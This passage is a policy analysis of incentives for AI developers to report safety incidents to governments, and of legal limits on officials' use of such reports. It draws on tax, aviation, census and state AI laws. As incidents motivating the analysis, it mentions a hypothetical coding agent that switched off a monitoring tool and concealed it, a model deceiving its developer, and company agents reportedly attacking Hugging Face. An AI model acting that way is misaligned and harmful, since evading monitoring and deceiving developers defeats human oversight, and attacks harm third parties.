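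Towery's earlier summary of the study reports that companies under continual IRS audit cut their reserves more than the others, although this difference was only weakly significant in the 2014 figures. These companies had the most to fear from the form because the IRS was already committed to auditing their returns.

Other research suggests the same. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* found that from 2008 to 2013, companies reported smaller uncertain tax benefits with no change in their cash tax rate. Strategic Finance's *Reactions to Schedule UTP* reports that about half of the companies that filed the form listed only one uncertain claim, and describes this as surprising given the size of their reserves.

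Manlove (2025) offers a kinder explanation in the working paper *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*, arguing that companies had been setting aside too much. Before the form, companies paid only 24 to 48 percent of their reserves to tax authorities in settlements. Afterwards that share rose by 21 to 28 percent relative to its average, and companies did not turn out to have reserved too little. In Manlove's view, the prospect of closer scrutiny made their accounts more accurate.

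Manlove accepts Towery's finding that companies kept the underlying claims, so the two disagree mainly about whether the new accounts were worse. Either way, the IRS received fewer disclosures than if companies had kept reserving as before. Barber, Hollie and Massel (2024), in *The concerns of linking IRS tax disclosures to financial statements*, report that the IRS began demanding more detail in December 2022, and they suspect this will encourage further changes in accounting.

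Whether a company had to disclose a tax claim depended on its own judgement about its reserve, and companies changed that judgement. California's duty to summarise assessments of internal use has the same weakness, because the company decides what to assess. AI developers may have more freedom than taxpayers, since a company has to justify its tax reserves to an outside auditor.

### Why protection worked for pilots and not for railroads

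American aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment by sending safety reports to an agency that can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and pilots, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that people who report also get immunity from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate.

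The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim note that it has uncovered safety information unavailable from other sources. That number doesn't show how many reports were made because of the legal protection. The FAA had also involved the industry early in the system's design, and people trusted NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines.

The experience of American railroads shows that protection isn't enough to get companies to report. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system and, as in aviation, asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Some of those withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. A company that sees no benefit from reporting may stay away even if reporting carries little risk.

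AI developers may have more in common with the railroads. A pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection for their licence, whereas a developer that reports one risks its share price and its standing with customers. Wei and Heim also point to the intense competition between AI companies and their reluctance to share details about their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

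Legal protection probably still helps. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though this was only what they expected to do. Gailmard and colleagues warn that under-reporting can occur in voluntary systems even when they offer liability protection.

Fear of how reports will be used can also do some good. Kesari found that complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, who can sue them. The prospect of a lawsuit may have led companies to protect their data better. Wei and Heim conclude that a single system seldom both punishes past failures and encourages people to share lessons, because the two aims require opposite designs. A government that wants both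 may need separate channels.

The conflict is sharpest over near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody. Near misses provide most of the lessons, but they are easy to hide because there is no victim to complain.

### What is known about AI developers

Research on AI reporting so far consists mainly of proposals. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, listed damage to reputation, legal liability and the loss of trade secrets among the risks that might deter developers from reporting. They also recognised that the intended recipients might misuse the information. They suggested safe harbours from liability, penalties for misreporting, and independent auditors. They also suggested that developers could tell only some agencies about the most sensitive capabilities.

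They also proposed removing companies' names from damaging reports. This would do little to ease companies' fear of government, because they wanted trustworthy agencies to still see the names. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only for a narrow set of severe events and leave lesser ones to voluntary reporting. Companies would then have fewer vague duties to dispute, but officials could still use a required report as leverage.

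AI companies' public statements reveal little about their reporting. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety might bring it disproportionate regulation, and OpenAI objected to the government's role in the release of GPT-5.6. Neither statement was a threat to report less, and a company that planned to would probably not announce it. On July 21, OpenAI said publicly that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a day after concluding they were probably responsible and only weeks after the Fable dispute. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so silence would have been risky.

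The breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to interpret. The breach happened in June 2026. OpenAI says it learned of it in August, and it reported it on September 10, which would be 10 to 40 days later. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so the report may have come within that limit or well after it, though it is unclear whether the breach would have counted as such an incident.

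OpenAI may have delayed its report because it feared the consequences, but it may also have needed time to confirm what had happened, fix the vulnerability or work out whom to tell. If OpenAI did not know about the breach during the earlier gap, from June to August, it had nothing to report, and the failure was in its monitoring. To show that fear caused the later delay, someone would need internal messages about the decision, or evidence that OpenAI reported similar incidents faster when it had less to fear from reporting.

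### Reasons to report anyway

A company that stays silent takes a risk too. In the earlier invented example of a firm facing an enforcement action, a brief incident report gave the government about $100 million of leverage. California can fine the firm at most $1 million for not filing, which is too little to make it file even if discovery were certain. But if discovery would also cost the firm $400 million in lost customers and harsher treatment by officials, it should file when it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 25 percent.

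Companies face heavier penalties for lying than for saying nothing. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important is a crime, and the European Commission can fine a developer for a wrong or missing answer. But prosecutors have to prove that a statement was false, and vague summaries are seldom false.

Employees make it harder for a company to hide an incident, because anyone who knows about it could report it. California's law protects certain safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and Jacob Coxon's public departure from Anthropic shows that some researchers will speak out even when doing so hurts them personally. Employees are a weaker check on a decision not to run a test, since nobody inside the company will know what the test would have found.

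From 2028, Illinois auditors will be able to compare a developer's promises with its internal controls, which should make it harder for the developer to leave a serious incident out of its reports. But the tax study suggests that companies under the closest scrutiny may try hardest to avoid creating a record. It will be harder to hide an incident from an auditor who can examine a model's activity logs than from one who sees only the reports that staff chose to write.

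Companies also want officials to believe them. In June 2026 Anthropic had to persuade the government that Fable's jailbreak was less serious than it looked, and it would have had a harder time if officials had recently caught it hiding something. Kolt and colleagues proposed a further incentive, which is to share safety information only with developers that contribute it. A developer would then have to report its own incidents and dangerous capabilities to get early warning of those in its rivals' models.

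These incentives are strongest for severe incidents that outsiders are likely to notice. They give a company much less reason to run an extra test or record a near miss that only two engineers saw.

### Measuring the effect

Kolt and colleagues, Wei and Heim, and Gailmard and colleagues all draw lessons from other industries. None measured whether AI developers report less because they fear how governments will use the reports.

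Such a study would be difficult. The IRS let Towery see companies' tax returns, so she could compare what they disclosed with what they had claimed. A researcher studying AI would need the confidential incident reports and a separate record of what had happened, perhaps from activity logs or auditors. California's yearly report will be too anonymised for this. With only a handful of frontier developers, a statistical comparison like Towery's would also tell us little.

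It would be easier to track what each developer publishes. If a company's transparency reports covered fewer kinds of test after the Fable dispute, even as its models became more capable, fear of the government could be one reason. The company might also have dropped tests that its models always passed, or decided that the details would help its rivals.

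## Can the law limit what a government does with safety reports?

A company has less reason to hold back a safety report if the law stops officials from using the report against it for unrelated purposes. American tax and census laws contain such rules. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois keep reports from the public but put almost no limits on what officials may do with them.

### Four kinds of protection

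People often confuse four protections. Secrecy from the public stops journalists, customers and rivals from reading a report. A use limitation forbids officials to take information collected for one purpose and use it for another. Data minimization means the government collects only what it needs, so officials have less to misuse. A firewall keeps the staff who receive safety reports apart from those who enforce the law, buy AI or make policy.

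Keeping safety reports from the public doesn't reduce the government's leverage. In the earlier hypothetical, $250 million of the government's $300 million in leverage came from better evidence for a lawsuit, which officials can use whether or not the public has seen it. The other $50 million came from the fear of a leak. Exempting the report from public-records law doesn't remove that fear, because officials can threaten to reveal the report only while it is secret.

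A use limitation would reduce the leverage, but how much would depend on its wording. If officials couldn't use the filing in any way, the lawsuit would again have a 10% chance of success, and only the $50 million of leverage from the possible leak would remain. If they couldn't cite the filing in court but could use it to decide where to look for other evidence, the chance of success might rise to 40%. The government would then still have $200 million of leverage, with $150 million from the evidence and $50 million from the possible leak.

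Minimization limits what an agency collects, and firewalls limit which officials can see it. An official who has never seen a filing can't time a demand to exploit it or hint that it may leak. But an agency that collects too little may miss a danger, and a strict firewall may keep a warning from the people who could act on it.

### What the AI laws allow

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. The legislature's stated reason was that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason does not address how officials themselves use the reports.

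Within the government, the law protects internal-use summaries more than incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a "specific need to know". It has no such duty for incident reports, which it or the Attorney General may send to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but not whether the recipient might use it for another purpose. The clause on sending reports doesn't mention the summaries, so a developer could argue that the office must not share them with anyone outside it.

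Late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential filings instead, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The change protected developers' secrets from rivals, but it also gave officials information that nobody else outside the company has.

Officials in New York have more freedom to share. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new AI office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other government body. The office must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the act, and may, but need not, consider trade secrets. It must restrict internal-use reports to staff "authorized to know" the information. This is weaker than California's rule because a superior could authorize people who don't need the information.

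New York's act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports filed under Section 1421 from public-records law, but the duty to file them is in Section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. The office can write rules to implement the act, so it might be able to limit how its staff use reports, though a later superintendent could repeal such a rule.

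Illinois has the weakest separation between receiving reports and enforcing the law. Developers must send incident reports directly to the Attorney General as well as the emergency agency, and only the Attorney General can sue them for penalties. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the Attorney General sues, but nothing stops the office from passing an incident report to the Attorney General.

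The Illinois audit rules are a better model. The auditor can read unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and forbid notes or copies. State officials then receive a redacted report, so an outside expert can check a company's claims without the government keeping the underlying documents. The act as passed requires developers to publish the redacted report and send it to both offices. Crowell & Moring described a lesser requirement, a summary and a copy on request.

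The European Union's AI Act limits what data officials may collect and what they may do with it. Article 78, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers, according to the text on activeMind.legal. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

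Article 78 doesn't stop the Commission from using a developer's answers to fine it, because enforcing the Act is one of the Commission's powers. However, under rules in force since August 10, 2026, which Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) summarises, the developer can see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. Under EU competition law, officials may use information from an investigation only for the purpose for which they acquired it, but Article 78 has no equally direct rule.

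President Trump's June order is the only one of the four American texts that mentions limits on use. It makes early access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but leaves officials to define them in a framework that was still unpublished in September. The order also gives nobody a right enforceable in court. A developer would be safer with a signed agreement that listed the permitted uses and the consequences if an agency broke it.

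| | Exempt from public-records law? | Who may receive reports | Bar on enforcement or other use? | Company's remedy for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services; incident reports may go to the Attorney General, legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | No | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, despite the apparent slip | AI office; any other government body at the office's discretion | No | None in the act, which creates no private right to sue |
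| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, including unredacted audit reports | Emergency agency and Attorney General; incident reports may go further, as in California | No | None in the act, which creates no private right to sue |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | No blanket exemption, but officials must protect confidential information | Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act; some foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | No bar on enforcing the Act; officials may request only necessary data | EU courts can review Commission decisions and award damages |
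| Executive Order 14409 | Not addressed; general exemptions for trade secrets and classified information may apply | Federal agencies in the voluntary framework | Left to the framework | None in the order |

The states couldn't close this gap by themselves, because state law can't control what a federal agency does with a report it has received. But California could refuse to send a report until the agency promised in writing to limit how it would use the report.

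### Stronger limits in older laws

Congress has already limited how the government can use security information that companies share. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can voluntarily give the government technical details of cyber threats and of their defences. No federal, state or local agency may use those details to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Agencies may still use them to develop cybersecurity rules, and law enforcement may use them to investigate certain serious crimes or prevent deaths. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the Act also protects against disclosure and the loss of legal privilege.

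The Act would cover only part of a typical AI incident report. It might cover a description of malicious code that an AI agent used to break into a network, but probably not an admission that a model had deceived its developer.

The Act has also been unreliable, because Congress gave it an expiry date. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and its restriction on regulatory use lapsed along with other protections, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. Information that companies had already shared stayed protected, but new disclosures were not protected. Congress revived the Act until January 30, 2026, and then, on February 3, revived it again until September 30. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that these short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law.

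Alger (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* that the House of Representatives approved a further extension in September, to December 11, 2026. Even if that extension became law, the Act would expire then without another. A company would have to check the Act's status before each disclosure, and its lawyers may well advise it to wait.

Census law has the strictest limits. The Census Bureau surveys businesses as well as households, and Section 9 of Title 13 forbids it to use individual answers for anything except statistics. Only the bureau's sworn staff may see them. In 1961, the Supreme Court held in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* that the law protected only the bureau's copies of census reports, so the Federal Trade Commission could demand the copies a company kept. Congress responded the following year by protecting the companies'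 copies too. No agency may now demand them, and nobody may use them in legal proceedings without the company's consent.

The FTC's October demands to Anthropic and OpenAI covered security incidents. Nothing in the state AI laws would stop the FTC from also asking the companies for their copies of reports they had filed in California, a gap that Congress closed for the census.

An AI regulator couldn't work under the full census rules, though, because its officials may have to act within hours on one company's report, something statisticians never need to do. Even the census rules failed during the Second World War, when Congress suspended them. In 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

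Tax law offers a more practical model. Congress rewrote Section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to misuse tax records. Everything a taxpayer files is confidential unless the statute makes an exception, and each exception specifies who may receive the information, for what purpose and by what procedure. Federal prosecutors investigating a crime unrelated to tax generally need a court order to see what someone filed. The Internal Revenue Service must keep records of many of its disclosures. Taxpayers can sue the government if an employee knowingly or negligently reads or discloses their information without authority, and can recover at least $1,000 for each violation.

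Section 6103 lets the IRS use a tax return to audit and penalise the person who filed it. The law mainly stops officials from using the return for other government business. An AI law could similarly let a safety agency use a company's safety report to punish a breach of safety rules, while stopping the Pentagon from using the report in a contract dispute.

### The agreement to share tax data

In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed an agreement that tested Section 6103. It let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ask the IRS for the addresses of people ICE wanted to deport. The departments relied on the section's exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, decided to resign after they signed. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS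 gave it about 47,000.

Courts treated the written agreement more favourably than the way the agencies carried it out. In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement because its terms followed the exception, and an appeals court upheld her decision in February 2026. But in November 2025 another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing. The statute requires an agency requesting information to supply the person's name and address, but the IRS had released addresses even when ICE had not supplied a usable one. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times. That month a judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use the addresses it had received. The government was then still appealing Kollar-Kotelly's decision.

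The dispute suggests that precise conditions are worth having. Judge Kollar-Kotelly could compare ICE's requests with a list of required details, whereas a court would struggle to enforce the "appropriate" use requirements in Trump's June order. But she acted more than three months after ICE received the addresses, and a court can't make officials forget what they have read. An AI company might give in to a demand long before a judge could rule, as Anthropic did within hours in the Fable case.

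The agreement also shows how a government can stretch an exception. Congress wrote this one for investigations of particular crimes, but officials used it for a request covering more than a million people. If an AI law let agencies use reports for "national security," officials could stretch that exception in the same way.

### Who the government's testers work for

Limits on sharing information depend on officials who can refuse an improper request, as the head of the IRS did under Nixon. Refusing is harder for an official whose superiors can dismiss them at any time, or who works directly for the person making the request.

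The Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, CAISSI, has been moving closer to the White House. In October 2026, CNA carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

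In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both news reports relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicize safety decisions and that officials might alter or tone down the unit's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

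The move could also increase the government's bargaining power over AI companies. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If CAISSI's staff reported to them, the people who tested an unreleased model would work for the people negotiating its release. A rule against sending reports to another agency wouldn't help, because the information would never leave the office.

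CAISSI already had little independence, because it belongs to the department that restricted Claude Fable 5. AP reported that CAISSI's director was dismissed in April, days after being hired, and that the unit has since stopped publishing its research. Without published findings, outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what officials later demanded.

There is a reasonable case for bringing testers closer to decision-makers. If officials had paid more attention to CAISSI's results before restricting Fable, they might have chosen a narrower order. Congress could preserve this benefit by requiring CAISSI to send technical findings about a danger to the White House while keeping its staff, raw results and company documents in a separate office. It could also give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for a good reason, though the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's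 power to protect executive officials from dismissal. Sending reports to a separate body, as aviation does with NASA, would avoid much of the problem.

### Would limits on use protect offenders?

The strongest argument against a use limitation is that it could help companies escape punishment. If the law barred every use of safety reports, a developer that had lied to customers about a model's safety could describe the problem in a report and then claim that investigators had learned everything from the report. That would harm the public more than some government misuse of the reports would.

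A law can reduce this risk by barring officials from using the report but letting them use evidence they find independently. American courts apply a strict version of this rule when the government gives witnesses immunity and forces them to testify. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors may not use the testimony or follow leads from it, and they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. This requirement can ruin a strong case. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were unaffected by his immunized testimony to Congress.

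The EU's top court adopted a looser rule in a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks. It held that national authorities could not use the Commission's information as evidence, but could consider it when deciding whether to open their own investigation. This makes offenders easier to catch, but it also lets officials use a company's report to find its weaknesses, as in the version of the invented example that left $200 million of leverage.

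For AI, the stricter rule seems better if the law combines it with a firewall, because investigators who have never seen a report can prove fairly easily that they didn't rely on it. They could still open a case based on a customer complaint, a whistleblower or their own tests. The law should also let officials penalise a company for a false or missing report, since the protection would otherwise cover the document that misled them.

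Access logs would help a company show which officials had read its report before making a demand. But they wouldn't record a conversation between two officials, and an agency might withhold them on security grounds. A judge could inspect a classified log privately, but only if the company had some way to bring a case.

A company would therefore need a right to sue, and the whistleblower protections in California's law are a useful model. If an employee of an AI developer shows that a protected disclosure contributed to punishment by the employer, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Congress could put the same burden on an agency that had read a company's safety report, which would make selective enforcement much easier to challenge.

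### A model clause and a test

A short clause for a federal statute might read as follows:

1. An agency may use a confidential safety report only to assess or reduce a risk described in it, or to penalise a false or missing report.
2. An agency may not use the report, or leads from it, in any other investigation, penalty, purchase, designation or negotiation. This rule also covers the company's own copies.
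3. An agency may use the same facts if it proves that it learned them from an independent source.
4. A measure under paragraph 1 must address the reported risk and end when the company has dealt with it.
5. The receiving office must log who reads the report and why, and give the company the log within 90 days. Anyone who reads the report may not work on an unrelated matter involving the company for two years.
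6. The company may sue the United States for a court order or damages. If officials involved in a decision against the company had access to the report, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without it.

The clause can be tested on the earlier hypothetical case, in which a coding agent switched off a monitoring tool and hid what it had done. The developer reported the incident and retrained the model. Months later, the Pentagon asked the developer to drop a contractual limit on surveillance. The developer refused, and officials cited the report to support designating the company a supply-chain risk.

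Under paragraph 1, the Pentagon could still protect its own systems by testing the retrained model and keeping it away from sensitive work until the tests showed that the repair had worked. Paragraph 4 would then require the Pentagon to lift the restriction. Officials could not make lifting it conditional on the developer accepting the surveillance work, because accepting that work would not reduce the risk of an agent hiding its actions.

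If the log showed that the contract negotiator had read the report before making the demand, the negotiator would have broken paragraph 5 and the Pentagon would have to justify the designation without the report. It might be able to, since it designated Anthropic without citing any safety filing. The model clause would remove the extra leverage from the report, but the Pentagon would keep its ordinary power to designate a supplier.

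The test also exposes a gap. If the National Security Agency found the same fault while testing the model through early access, the Pentagon could call those tests an independent source under paragraph 3. Congress could close this gap by treating early-access results as part of the company's report. The Pentagon could still act on a danger the tests revealed, but its buyers could no longer use the results to negotiate a lower price. A developer that joins the voluntary testing scheme gives the government access for safety purposes, and it may not join again if its largest customer uses the results against it in a contract negotiation. Some officials would still see this restriction as a waste of good information.

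## Would public disclosure remove the government's advantage?

Instead of limiting how officials use confidential safety reports, lawmakers could require companies to publish them. Officials would then have nothing to leak and would find it harder to bluff, but they would keep their legal powers, which account for most of the pressure in the hypothetical example. In 2026, however, the US government increased secrecy by telling its model testers to stop publishing their findings and keeping the rules of its new testing programme secret.

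### Knowing something and being able to act on it

Confidential information gives the government leverage only if the government can act on it. NASA holds pilots' confidential safety reports but has little leverage over the pilots, because it can't punish them. The Commerce Department had enormous leverage over Anthropic in June, when it restricted a model already on the market because of a flaw Amazon had found.

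Publication ends the information asymmetry but has a more limited effect on the government's leverage. In the invented example, a firm's confidential filing raised the chance of a successful $500 million enforcement action from 10% to 60% and created a 25% risk of a leak that would cost $200 million.

| Expected cost of refusing | Filing confidential | Filing published | Published, and comparison with rivals halves the chance of success |
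|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action | 0.6 × $500m = $300m | 0.6 × $500m = $300m | 0.3 × $500m = $150m |
| Leak | 0.25 × $200m = $50m | none | none |
| Most the firm would concede | $350m | $300m | $150m |

Public disclosure would remove only part of the government's advantage. Officials can't threaten to reveal information that anyone can read, so the $50 million tied to that threat would disappear. The $300 million tied to possible prosecution would remain, because prosecutors can use a public admission as easily as a confidential one.

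The last column assumes that rivals publish too and that their records show the same fault. The firm could then argue that officials had singled it out, and a court might be less willing to uphold the action. Halving the government's chance of success is generous to the firm, because courts readily accept an agency's reasons for treating two companies differently. Even then, the firm would concede up to $150 million, compared with $50 million if it had never written the report. But if the rivals' records showed that they had fixed the fault cheaply, the government's chance of success might rise to 80% and the most the firm would concede to $400 million.

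Publication protects the firm from government pressure, but it could turn a possible $200 million loss from a leak into a certain one. Officials can't use that certain loss as leverage, because the firm can't avoid it by making concessions. Many firms would still prefer the smaller risk of a leak. The loss would probably be lower if every developer had to publish, since customers who left would find similar admissions from other developers.

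### The case for publishing

Publication could do more good than the $50 million suggests. In an earlier example, four developers each filed one late report, and an agency fined only the developer that had criticised the government. If the reports were public, that developer could find its rivals' three late filings in an afternoon. Courts usually demand this kind of evidence before they let a company see the government's own files. Journalists used public mortgage records to make a similar comparison when they tested the housing director's accusations against Democrats.

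Outsiders could also check whether a danger was real. If comparable test results for every leading model had been public in June, security experts could have pointed out on the first day that older models found the same software flaws as Fable. Car safety works this way, with the federal road-safety agency crashing cars into walls, analysing the results and publishing them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A carmaker that suspects unfair treatment can look up how its competitors' cars performed.

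The government would keep some of its advantages, however. The Pentagon could still designate a supplier as a risk, and the Commerce Department could still demand an export licence. Officials would also keep what they had learned from their own tests, because a law requiring companies to publish their reports would not cover results the companies had never seen.

Officials may also understand a published report better than most readers. An NSA analyst could connect a vague sentence about a monitoring failure with intelligence about hackers who had targeted the same company. This advantage is probably large in cybersecurity but smaller in other areas, because academics and rival developers would read the reports too.

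### What companies may black out

State AI laws let large developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised this exception in draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. A testing method could qualify, as could the fact that a developer had achieved a certain capability.

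A valid redaction can hide what the public most needs to know. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and outsiders could not judge whether the test was any good. Companies can also redact material when their claim to secrecy is weak, because courts often rule on such claims only after someone challenges them. The draft bills required companies to describe and justify their redactions but gave the state no procedure for disputing them. California's final law is similar, though it requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years.

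A redaction can give the government leverage if officials can read the missing passage and the public can't. In every draft except California's, a state office could ask for the unredacted version of a document that was supposed to be public. The redacted passages would often be the ones that could hurt the company most.

Hattingh proposes that companies be barred from redacting a trade secret if the public needs that information to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Developers would also have to submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's side. The first change would reduce what only the government knows. The second could increase it, because the attorney general would receive every redacted passage. The attorney general could also threaten to contest a redaction to win an unrelated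 favour. Hattingh also suggests that an independent body could review the redactions, which would give the attorney general less to bargain with.

States have a reason to decide soon whether to make safety information public. The Constitution treats trade secrets as property, so a state that publishes them may have to pay compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto could be owed compensation for the disclosure of pesticide data it had filed while the government guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it filed after the law allowed disclosure. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law on publishing tobacco ingredients. No one had promised the companies secrecy, but American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

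California has been collecting confidential incident reports since January 2026. If the state later decided to publish incident reports, publishing new ones would be much easier than publishing those it already holds. The longer developers file confidentially, the more reasonably they can claim to expect confidentiality.

### What publication would cost

A detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help other developers repair theirs, but it can also show attackers what to try. This risk is greatest for working jailbreaks, unpatched software flaws and test results on biological weapons. Officials need such details quickly, but most readers don't.

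Public disclosure would also lead companies to write less. American firms reduced their tax reserves to avoid describing doubtful claims on a form that only the tax authority would see. AI developers have at least as much reason to be careful with a report that customers, journalists and lawyers can read. If they published vague reports, the regulator would learn less too, and they would probably leave out near misses first.

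Publication would also give other people leverage. Suppose customers' lawyers read the invented firm's report and brought a lawsuit with a 30% chance of winning $300 million. The firm would pay up to $90 million to settle, which is more than the $50 million in pressure that publication removed by ending the threat of a leak. Private lawyers are less dangerous than officials in one respect, since they mostly want money and can't make a company drop a limit on military use. Rivals could also quote the report to the firm's customers or copy the firm's safeguards.

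Foreign governments could use the reports too. The European Commission might read an incident report published in California and formally demand the details the company left out. A hostile intelligence service could learn which developer was worst at detecting intruders. Neither has to persuade American courts or voters that it is treating the company fairly, so publication would do little to restrain them.

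### The turn to secrecy in 2026

The Commerce Department's testing unit, then called CAISI, used to publish assessments comparing AI models' capabilities. In June, about a week after President Trump signed his order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the unit to stop publishing these assessments while they put the order into effect (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times). The White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

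Unnamed sources told the Journal that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said Cairncross was protecting the public and promoting innovation. CAISI kept testing models internally, so the government continued to learn about them after the public reports stopped. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had ended, and in November the unit, since renamed CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing them, according to the Associated Press.

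The administration then finished its framework for testing models before release but didn't publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that an official had confirmed the framework was complete but would not describe it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House later showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unreleased.

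On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sued four federal bodies on September 1, as it announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

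The refusal came on October 30, with an index of what the government was keeping back. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes its contents:

- The framework itself, dated July 31, is seven pages long. The government withheld it on grounds that include national security.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May was the only record that the government offered on its legal authority. It withheld the draft as privileged.
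- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release. They run from June 25 to September 17.

The government said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it couldn't separate out even part of a page for release. This seems to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified, because FOIA's national security exemption applies only to classified information. Officials may have classified the document later, or the August report may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

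The 28 messages matter most for bargaining power because they suggest that officials had been telling companies which customers could have early access, and a company's revenue and reputation can depend on such decisions. The government justified withholding the messages partly on the grounds that the customers' names came from confidential lists that companies had submitted.

### Why secret rules give officials more discretion

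A rule restrains officials only if someone can show that they broke it. Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it scores 70 or higher on a government test. Officials delay one developer's model, which scored 68, and let through a rival's, which scored 74. If the scores and the threshold were public, the first developer could prove the mistake immediately. If both are secret, the developer may not even suspect a mistake. Officials could also lower the threshold after seeing the results and say that they had applied the rule.

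If the government keeps its findings secret, a company that knows the rule still can't tell officials that they have misread a test or that older models can do the same thing. It has to guess what they know when deciding whether to give in.

Protect Democracy argues that this administration can't be trusted with such freedom, because it has played companies off against one another and retaliated against AI companies that held to limits on how it could use their technology. The nonprofit is not neutral, since it is suing the government, but a federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. The nonprofit also gave the court a sworn declaration from an investor, who complained of having to make decisions about an industry whose federal rules only officials and undisclosed participants could read (Protect Democracy, 2026).

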